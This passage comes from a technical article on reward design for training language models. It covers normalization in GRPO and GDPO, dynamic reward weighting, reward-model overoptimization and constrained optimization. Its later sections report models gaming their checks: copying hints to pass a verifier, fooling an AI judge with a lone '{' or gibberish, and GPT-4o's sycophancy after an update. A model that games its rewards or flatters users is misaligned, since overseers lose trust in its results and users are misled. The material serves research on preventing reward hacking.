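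Every run that kept this extra reward under ordinary GRPO collapsed. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in predictability, so training favoured familiar situations. The agents then succeeded less often, which produced more such groups. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, and final success was 1% or lower each time. The size of the largest advantages showed no trend over this tenfold range.

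Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised success to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the extra reward. Keeping the division but dropping the all-failed groups gave 39.6%. The extra reward did not help, since training with neither the reward nor the division reached 52.6%.

A program checked the predictions, so the reward was not learned, and many of the comparisons rest on a single run. But the cancellation is simple arithmetic and applies to any score. Whether it ruins training depends on what gets a higher score when nothing else differs.

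Of the designs in the previous section, a plain gate avoids the problem because it gives every wrong answer 0, so an all-wrong group has no effect. Narrow score bands such as HERO's don't avoid it if the algorithm then divides by the standard deviation, because the division stretches the lower band to full size.

Developers can also change the algorithm. *Checking the Checkers* describes two variants of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal. With a combined reward, a filter like DAPO's has to use only the verified part, because learned scores are almost never equal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division is useful because it adapts the step size to how much rewards vary on each prompt.

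### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, a method from NVIDIA, keeps the division but applies it to each reward before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) motivates this change with an example of two responses scored on two pass/fail rewards. The first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives the same advantages, (−0.71, 0.71), in both cases, although the second response did better when it earned both rewards. GDPO gives (−0.71, 0.71) when the second response earns one reward and (−1.41, 1.41) when it earns both.

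The example shows less than it seems to, because with only two responses, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. A single reward would lose the same information. Liu and colleagues also give a case with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added.

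With four responses, GRPO and GDPO can produce different rankings. Suppose only the first response earns the first reward, the second and third earn only the second reward, and the fourth earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage because each has a total reward of 1. GDPO gives the four responses advantages of 0.73, 0.42, 0.42 and −1.58, before a final step that rescales advantages across the whole training batch. The first response has the highest advantage because fewer responses earned the first reward than the second.

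Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, with the other responses fixed, GRPO's advantage depends on a response's rewards only through their weighted sum. This is a defect only if the weights fail to express what the developer wants. A developer who gave two rewards equal weights has apparently asked the algorithm to treat the first three responses alike.

### What separate normalization discards

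Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the objective that GDPO follows if the normalizing statistics are treated as constants. On each prompt, this objective divides a reward's weight w by σ, the reward's standard deviation within the group, so the relative weights of the rewards differ from prompt to prompt. For pass/fail rewards in groups of four, σ hardly varies when it isn't zero, so this matters mainly for continuous scores such as learned rewards.

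A right answer can lose its lead as a result. Suppose one answer in four is right and has a learned score of 0.4, while the wrong ones have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the plain totals are 1.4 for the right answer and at most 0.6 for the others. GDPO centres each reward and divides it by its own standard deviation, which is only 0.07 for the learned scores. The right answer then gets 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets −0.58 + 1.41 = 0.84, so training favours that wrong answer most. A weighting that always ranks right answers above wrong ones in a plain sum therefore doesn't guarantee that ranking under GDPO.

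In return, GDPO keeps the effect of a small learned weight small in all-wrong groups. The four answers from the start of this section get 0.01 times their normalized scores, and these values stay small as long as other prompts in the batch have mixed results. A reward model also cannot dominate the sum just because its scores grow during training. But GDPO still discards the size of the differences between scores, as HERO's rescaling does. When Wang tried separate normalization on ALFWorld, training did not collapse, but success in the final evaluation was 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs, compared with an average of 44.1% for GRPO without the extra reward.

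Normalizing the rewards separately also doesn't remove the effect of correlation between them. If the check has weight 1, the learned score has weight 0.3 and their correlation is 0.5, the combined score has a covariance of 1.15 with the check and 0.80 with the learned score, which are much closer to each other than the weights are. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by decorrelating the rewards first. With weights of 1 and 0.3, however, their correction makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the correction lowered the average format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

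### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, and programming. Programs checked all the rewards. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B model | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, 3B model | Accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
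| | Correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5B model | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, 7B model | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests programming, 7B model | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Over the length limit | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The two mathematics models had scored 29.8% and 55.4% on AIME before this training, so GDPO did better there only in losing less accuracy than GRPO while shortening the answers. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model's accuracy differed by less than a point between the methods. When the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

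Part of the gain may come from different effective weights. In the tool-calling task, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so format has little influence in a plain sum and more when each reward is normalized. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would help test this. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation did worse on format than either method, with 0% of responses correctly formatted. This and Wang's result suggest that no single treatment of the standard deviation is safe for every mix of rewards.

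Other teams' results are mixed. Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards in coding experiments. GRPO and GDPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other on three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on a 7B model. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, normalized rewards separately for image captioning and found that this worked better than plain GRPO. Their rewards were closer to learned rewards, since AI models judged the captions' accuracy, coverage and style.

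Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the reward weights. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With either method, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. For GRPO, groups in which every answer is wrong may also contribute, because the length reward acts at full strength there whatever its weight. This cannot fully explain the result, since GDPO was just as insensitive to the weight.

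Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than reducing its weight. With this restriction, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME instead of 53.1%, but overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight of the length reward also had steadier effects with the restriction in place.

### Using learned scores only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate uses a learned model when all answers in a group fail, which is where a small learned weight stops working. It does not multiply the learned step scores by a weight, and it normalizes them within the group. Normalizing guards against a model that inflates every score, but it also cancels the scale of the scores, as in the worked case. A reward model that scores the answers almost equally therefore affects training as much as one that scores them far apart.

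Even so, the smaller model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points, from 24.8% to 27.8%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no learned scores, averaged 26.6%. The 20% gain for the smaller model is the average of its relative gains on the six benchmarks, and most of it comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The 7B model's average accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

The ablations support the gate more strongly than the learned scores. Using the step scores on every prompt, without the check, lowered the smaller model's average to 21.7. A cruder method, which multiplies the step scores into one score per answer, averaged 10.0 when it replaced the check and 26.7 when it acted only on groups where every answer was wrong. Adding the verified reward to the step scores on every prompt, with weights up to 1, did not consistently improve results.

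Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model only on MATH problems that it had failed on every attempt. After training with VeriGate, it solved 35.0% of MATH-500, compared with 20.0% after GRPO, which gets almost no training signal from such problems. On the hard problems themselves, the average verified reward was still only 0.016. A second step-scoring model, not used in training, rated VeriGate's reasoning higher than the cruder method's (0.14 against 0.03), but the two methods reached correct final answers about equally rarely.

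A learned signal at full strength can help in groups where every answer is wrong, at least when the scores track mathematical correctness and the check governs all groups with both right and wrong answers. VeriGate's scoring model rates steps for soundness, whereas Wang's extra reward measured something only loosely related to success. A reward model trained on preferences for tone could be closer to Wang's case. To weaken the signal in that case, a developer has to shrink the advantages after normalization, because normalization cancels the effect of shrinking the scores beforehand.

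### Changing the weights on purpose

If effective weights drift anyway, a developer might prefer to steer them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two methods and tests them mainly on Qwen3-8B, with program-checked rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. (The clarity check looks for words such as "first" and "second".)

One method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, so the relative weights of the rewards stay the same. The number is higher when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front found so far. Under GRPO this should have almost no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor that all the responses share. The results under GRPO are mixed. Compared with fixed weights, average response length fell from 701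 to 619 tokens in one setting and rose from 650 to 731 in another, and differences of that size may be mostly chance. In algorithms without this division, the factor works like a changing learning rate.

The other method does change the balance. At each step it computes the gradient of each average reward, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that reward fastest. It then updates the weights by

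wᵢ ← wᵢ exp( η Iᵢ / μ ), with Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · ( ∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K )

and rescales them to add up to 1. Here η is the learning rate, and μ controls how fast the weights move. A reward gains weight if it still has a large gradient of its own and if learning it also helps the others. In the experiments, the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2 and most of the difference went to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

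With GRPO, this method matched the best of three fixed settings on accuracy (0.836), and its responses were clearer and shorter than those from all three, at 650 tokens against 831 or more. It also reached its Pareto front in an average of 62.6 steps instead of 71.5. With two other algorithms, it needed 1.3 and 8.2 fewer steps.

These results suggest that dynamic weights make training faster or better. They don't establish the paper's claim that dynamic weights reach parts of the Pareto front that fixed weights miss. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal, so if another run beats a fixed-weight run on every reward, that shows only that the fixed-weight run had not finished optimizing. To show a new trade-off, the paper would need a policy that no fixed weights could reach even with full training.

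In one case, training settings also affected response length more than the weighting method did. With REINFORCE and the same fixed weights, responses averaged 837 tokens in the first set of experiments and 1,375 in the second, which used a different learning-rate schedule and effectively no clipping. In the second set, the gradient-based method reduced the average only to 1,202 tokens. For REINFORCE in the first set, the paper reports the fastest of three runs.

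### When one reward falls as the total rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study runs in which some rewards improve while others get worse. They derive a condition that predicts which way each reward will move. Suppose training takes a small step of size η with a KL penalty that holds it close to the current policy. As in the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the new probability of a response y is proportional to π(y) exp( η R(y) ). For small η this is about π(y) ( 1 + η ( R(y) − E[R] ) ), so the average of any reward r changes by

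change in E[r] ≈ η Cov( r, R )

where the covariance is over responses from the current policy, averaged over prompts. A reward improves if responses with a high total also tend to score high on it, and falls if they tend to score low.

For a weighted sum, the covariance with the verified reward is

Cov( r_v, R ) = w_v Var( r_v ) + w_p Cov( r_v, r_p )

With a pass/fail check and a single prompt that the model solves with probability q, this simplifies to

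q(1 − q) ( w_v − w_p d )

where d is how much higher wrong answers score than right ones, on average, on the learned reward. Accuracy falls when d is above w_v / w_p, the same lead at which a single wrong answer outscores a right one. The total still rises, because its covariance with itself is a variance and cannot be negative. The sign can also change during training, since d depends on what the model currently writes. The factor q(1 − q) shrinks near 0 and 1, so before any normalization a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time has about a twenty-fifth of the influence of one it solves half the time.

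Lu and Jiang turn the condition into a method, covariance-targeted weight adaptation. It tracks a running average of the covariance between each reward and the advantages that training applies after clipping. When the average for a reward drops below a target, the method raises that reward's weight. Lagrange multipliers also adjust weights during training, but based on a reward's level instead of its covariance. The method takes less computation than gradient-based weighting because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each reward.

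The team trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, again with program-checked rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One model quickly lost accuracy and produced short, clear-looking answers under both fixed weights and the earlier gradient-based weighting. Covariance targets balanced the rewards better on all three models, although a Lagrangian method gave slightly higher accuracy on two of them, with lower scores on the other rewards. The evidence consists mainly of training curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

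This method's gain, too, comes from how training proceeds. The same procedures caused interference on some models but not on others, which suggests that the interference came from the optimization rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the rewards. The method's targets also make sense only until the policy reaches the Pareto front, where no choice of weights can raise all the rewards at once.

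## What happens when either reward is gamed

Both scores are proxies for the quality that the developer cares about, and training can raise a proxy in ways that leave quality unchanged or lower it. The results on weights and Pareto fronts so far ignore this problem and assume that a higher score always means a better response. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

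### Overoptimization of learned rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge and treated its score as the true or "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

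The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: G(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d (α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with samples up to n = 60,000.

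At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

More preference data also delays the peak, but the 2022 experiments gave no clear formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of K, then

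gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of log N. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling and risks lowering true reward. Ten times as much data extends the useful KL distance by only about 2.3.

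The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, one in log M explained 99.0%, and one in √M explained 80.3%. The data therefore supports very slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. The team used no human labels and trained no policies.

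Experiments with human preference data show a similar pattern. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's reward no longer carried over to the second's. This test misses any flaw that both models share.

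However, optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every response, which is as harmless as shifting a learned reward's zero point. Quality falls only if optimization favors the responses that the proxy overrates.

### Why a fixed weight goes wrong

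Overoptimization changes how much true quality a point of learned score buys. Suppose the learned score rises by one point for each unit of d, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at larger distances. The true value of another point is then the slope of the gold curve. For best-of-n, which has the simpler formula, the slope is

G′(d) = α − 2βd

Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a developer for whom passing the check is worth two points of true quality:

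| Learned score (equal to d) | True quality | True value of another learned point | Learned points a pass should be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no finite number |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 | none: more learned score does harm |

Weighting the check and the learned score 2 to 1 matches the developer's preference only at the start. By the time the learned score reaches 1.6, the ratio should be 10 to 1, and past the peak at 2, the learned score should get no positive weight. A developer who knew where the peak was could stop rewarding increases in the learned score beyond it.

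Gaming also makes the Pareto front misleading. Suppose policy X passes the check 90% of the time with a learned score of 1, and policy Y passes 80% of the time with a learned score of 3. Neither dominates the other on the measured scores, and with a weight of 2 on the check and 1 on the learned score, Y has the higher weighted sum, 4.6 to 2.8. But both have a true quality of 0.75, so X is the better policy. Methods that adjust the weights during training, such as covariance targets, cannot correct this by themselves because they compute the weights from the measured rewards.

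A fixed weight can cope with simple noise. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

points of true reward, however high the score goes. If the two variances are equal, every learned point is worth half a point, and doubling the weight on the check corrects for it. The decline in the gold score therefore needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

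Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and they did not test it.

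### When the check accepts wrong answers

Models can also learn to game a check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites work on puzzles in which a model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule, and the check tested only those labels. Anthropic found that models also learned such tricks in its production training environments, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) starts from that finding.

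*Verifier Errors in RLVR* measures the damage on an artificial task whose correct answers are always known. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, must use a table to replace each of six digits with two others, giving a twelve-digit answer. The check reads only the last two digits. Every prompt also includes a hint that has those two digits right but at least one error in the other ten. The model can therefore pass the check by copying the hint, without solving the task.

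The model first imitated demonstrations, of which 30% solved the task, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the share of responses that passed the check rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures are averages over five runs, and both changes occurred in every run.

The check gives correct answers and copied hints the same reward, but training did not affect them equally. Wrong answers that passed made up 39.1% of responses at the start, more than the correct ones, and more common responses contribute more to each update. An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make copying even more likely. In a simpler simulation from the same paper, correctness rose throughout the recorded training when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the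 start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

The language model experiment is close to a worst case because the model was tiny, the prompt supplied the exploit, earlier training had demonstrated it, and there was no KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that two equally rewarded responses keep their original ratio. With the penalty, if every prompt started with the same mix of responses, the share of correct answers would rise toward about 44% as the rejected responses disappeared. The penalty would prevent the collapse, but it would not make the model prefer correct answers to copied hints.

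The paper also proves, more generally, that no monitor can detect these errors from the complete record of prompts, responses and check results alone, because that record would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Collecting more results from the same check does not help.

### Penalties for known tricks

If a developer knows how models game a check, the obvious remedy is to penalize it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice medical questions. The models had to reason inside a marked block and then give an answer, but some put the answer in the block without any reasoning, and others wrote their reasoning outside it. The reward was

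R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The early-answer penalty applies if the text in the block is too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies if too many words come before the block. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties. The hacking rate is the share of responses that break either rule.

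| Model and questions | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Hacking rate without | Hacking rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam as in training | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam as in training | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

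The penalties clearly reduced rule-breaking for Qwen. With only 200 questions in each test set, Llama's changes in either direction could be due to chance. The hacking rate is also measured with the same kind of rules as the penalties, so a model that learned to give away the answer in different words would count as honest. In a separate survey, 15 people generally preferred the penalized Llama's responses to those of the original Llama, but the original had none of this training, so the survey does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

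### Does a second signal protect the first?

Compare an honest response with one that exploits a flaw in reward 1. Let g be how much the exploit gains on reward 1 and l how much it loses on reward 2. A weighted sum favors the honest response only if

w₂ l > w₁ g

The second reward must therefore score the exploit lower by enough to outweigh the gain. This is easier when the flaw is in the pass/fail check, because fooling it gains at most 1, while raw learned scores have no upper limit.

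In the digit task, suppose the developer adds a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reward model with weight 0.1. If the reward model scores correct answers two points higher than copied hints, the ratio of correct answers to copied hints rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and correct answers go from 44% to 85% of accepted answers. If it instead scores copied hints two points higher, correct answers fall to about 10%.

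Experiments confirm that a signal with different flaws can help. VARL's discriminator almost eliminated cheating in Countdown-Code. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the second signal is an audit that reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, was enough to reach 95.2% correctness when training also lowered the probability of the errors that audits found. Unlike a reward model, though, the audits were always right.

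Checks can restrain a learned reward in the same way. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such designs. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code, rewards good reasoning only if the program works. PURE, a method for mathematics, combines a reward model's scores for individual reasoning steps with a small verified part to suppress gaming of those scores. But a check protects only against gaming that makes the response fail the check. If a model pads a correct answer with flattery, the answer still passes, so l is zero and the check doesn't discourage the padding, whatever its weight.

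A second reward model may have the same weakness as the first. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If all the reward models overrate long answers, adding their scores together does not remove the incentive to write long answers.

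Correcting one known bias may not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds the same kind of overoptimization curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate but did not reduce the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

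How a developer combines the signals also matters. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to recheck mathematics answers that a rule-based check had rejected. The rules were over 99% precise but rejected about 14% of correct answers. When an ordinary language model did the rechecking during training, the trained model's average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when training used the rules alone.

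The team then fine-tuned the second judge to recognize correct answers. It became more accurate on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations the policy learned to fool it with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Rewards rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy collapsed. In this design an answer needs to fool only one of the two judges, whereas under a gate it would have to fool both. The second judge therefore adds its own weaknesses to those of the first.

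The ordinary judge was also vulnerable, accepting empty symbols such as "{" in 23.6% of direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning accepted such symbols only 0.2% of the time, and its rewards stayed close to true accuracy throughout training.

Adding a reward can also weaken one that was working. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update made several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check, and it began withdrawing the update after three days. Trials with a small number of users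 had looked good before the launch, but they also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they were liable to miss sycophancy for the same reason as the new reward.

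## Limits instead of weights

Adding a reward to a weighted sum reduces the relative weight of the existing rewards, which OpenAI believes helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum level for one reward and optimizing another. For example, the goal might be the best-liked code among programs that pass at least 95% of their tests.

### The epsilon-constraint method

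Operations researchers call this the epsilon-constraint method, after the Greek letter that usually stands for the required level. The planner picks one objective to optimize and turns the others into requirements. For an answer y with verified reward r_v and learned reward r_p, one version is

maximize r_p(y) subject to r_v(y) ≥ θ

where θ is the constraint threshold. Answers A, B and C from the coding example scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on tests passed and learned score, and no weights made C win. A suitable threshold does:

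| Threshold on tests passed | Answers that qualify | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | B |
| Above 0, up to 0.4 | A, C | C |
| Above 0.4, up to 1 | A | A |

The threshold is a vertical line on the diagram, and the method discards everything to its left. B beat C in the weighted sum whenever the learned score had most of the weight, but the threshold now excludes B. In the article example, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.7 selects article B, which has decent prose and which no weights could rank first.

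The general result goes back to Chankong and Haimes (1983). *Mathematical Programming Techniques in Multiobjective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2007) states that an option is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are thresholds that make it the best choice whichever objective is optimized, with the other objectives held to their thresholds. A Pareto-optimal option's own scores work as the thresholds, because any option that met them and did better on the remaining objective would dominate it, which Pareto optimality rules out. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the front, so the result holds even where the front has dents.

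### Where thresholds cause trouble

There may be no answer that meets every threshold. Suppose a developer wants the shortest answer that scores at least 0.5 on the tests and at least 0.5 on the learned reward. A meets the test threshold and B meets the reward threshold, but no answer meets both, so the method returns nothing.

The method can also return an option that another one dominates. Suppose a fourth answer, E, scores (0.7, 0.4). With a threshold of 0.3, C and E tie for the best learned score, and the method may return C although E passes more tests. C is only weakly efficient, meaning that no other answer is strictly better on every reward. Laumanns, Thiele and Zitzler, in *An Adaptive Scheme to Generate the Pareto Front*, solve this with a second optimization that maximizes the sum of the other objectives among the options tied for the best score. Here it selects E.

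Laumanns and colleagues mainly address how to choose the thresholds when a planner wants the whole Pareto front. The traditional method raises the threshold in equal steps. Large steps skip options, and small steps waste runs on stretches that contain none. Laumanns and colleagues construct a problem with n yes-or-no decisions and n + 1 Pareto-optimal options, on which equal steps need at least (2ⁿ − 2)/4 runs to find them all. With 20 decisions, that is about 262,000 runs for 21 options.

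Their scheme sets each threshold from the previous result. In the coding example, it starts with no requirement and finds B, which passes no tests. It then requires more than 0 and finds C. Finally, it requires more than 0.4 and finds A, which passes every test, so it stops. With two objectives and k Pareto-optimal options, the scheme needs at most 2k + 1 runs, or 43 for the 21 options above. The number rises quickly with a third objective. A packing problem with 100 items and three objectives had 6,501 Pareto-optimal options, and finding them took 644,689 runs and 255 hours of processor time. Even 43 runs would be a lot if each one meant training a language model.

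Thresholds can also make each run harder. Ehrgott (2006) looks at problems with whole-number decisions, such as which crew takes which flight. The common methods either find only supported options or add constraints that can make the computation prohibitively long.

### Softer limits

*Improved ε-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Programming* (Ehrgott and Ruzika, 2008) identifies two weaknesses of the ε-constraint method: there is no easy way to check that a solution is properly efficient, and the constraints are inflexible. The paper proposes a fix for each, then combines the two fixes.

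The first repair gives a small bonus for exceeding the threshold. With two rewards, it amounts to

maximize r_p(y) + γ s subject to r_v(y) − s ≥ θ and s ≥ 0

The slack variable s measures how far the answer is above the threshold. Since a larger s raises the total, the best choice is s = r_v(y) − θ. The method therefore maximizes the weighted sum r_p + γ r_v among the answers that meet the threshold. Any positive γ now ranks E above C. Without E, a threshold of 0.3 still selects C when γ is below 2/3 and selects A when γ is above it.

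Amiri Khorasani and Khorram (2023), in *Modification of Some Scalarization Approaches for Multiobjective Optimization*, apply the same idea to related methods. They prove that with a positive bonus, every solution is Pareto-optimal. If the solution also exceeds every threshold, it is properly efficient, so the exchange rates around it have a finite bound. The proof applies Geoffrion's theorem on weighted sums to the options that meet the thresholds.

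The second repair allows an answer to miss the threshold at a price:

maximize r_p(y) − ν t subject to r_v(y) + t ≥ θ and t ≥ 0

The variable t is the shortfall and ν is the penalty per unit of shortfall. With a threshold of 0.5 on tests passed, A scores 0, B scores 1 − 0.5ν and C scores 0.4 − 0.1ν. B scores highest if ν is below 1.5, C if ν is between 1.5 and 4, and A if ν is above 4. A rigid threshold of 0.5 would rule out C for a shortfall of 0.1.

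A method with both a penalty and a bonus needs the penalty to be larger. If the bonus is larger, s and t can grow together and raise the total without limit, as Amiri Khorasani and Khorram point out. If the penalty and bonus are equal, the total is an ordinary weighted sum of the two rewards, which can't find C. To find points in a dent, the method has to weight the constrained reward differently above and below the threshold.

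The same paper builds on a method that takes its thresholds from the scores of an option known to exist, so the thresholds can always be met. A developer could do the same by requiring a new model to match the current model's pass rate.

Chebyshev scalarization sets a limit on every reward at once. It picks the option with the smallest value of max{ λ_v ( z_v − r_v ), λ_p ( z_p − r_p ) }, where z_v and z_p are ideal scores and the λs are positive weights. This is like lowering a shared cap on the weighted shortfalls until a single option is left. A Pareto-optimal option wins if each weight is 1 divided by the option's shortfall on that reward, measured from a point slightly better than the ideal. Like a plain threshold, the method guarantees only a weakly efficient option unless the winner is unique.

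### Limits on a policy's averages

The options so far were single answers. When the options are policies, developers can set limits on average rewards, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between situations, called states, and chooses an action in each.) The problem is to

maximize J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Jₙ(π) ≥ θₙ

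where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's average on reward i. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the states are prompts and the actions are responses.

A limit on averages doesn't select C. If the average share of tests passed must be at least 0.4, a policy that writes A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time meets the limit with an average learned score of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a policy that always writes C.

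Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that with a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with limits the best policy may have to randomize. It needs to randomize in at most as many states as there are limits. A language model with one limit and no KL penalty could therefore give a fixed response to each prompt except one, and randomize only on that prompt.

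Deterministic policies can be much worse than randomized ones and are also harder to find. For agents that act over many steps, checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof shows that a fast method for this check could also determine whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start, which is a famously hard problem.

### An example with two states

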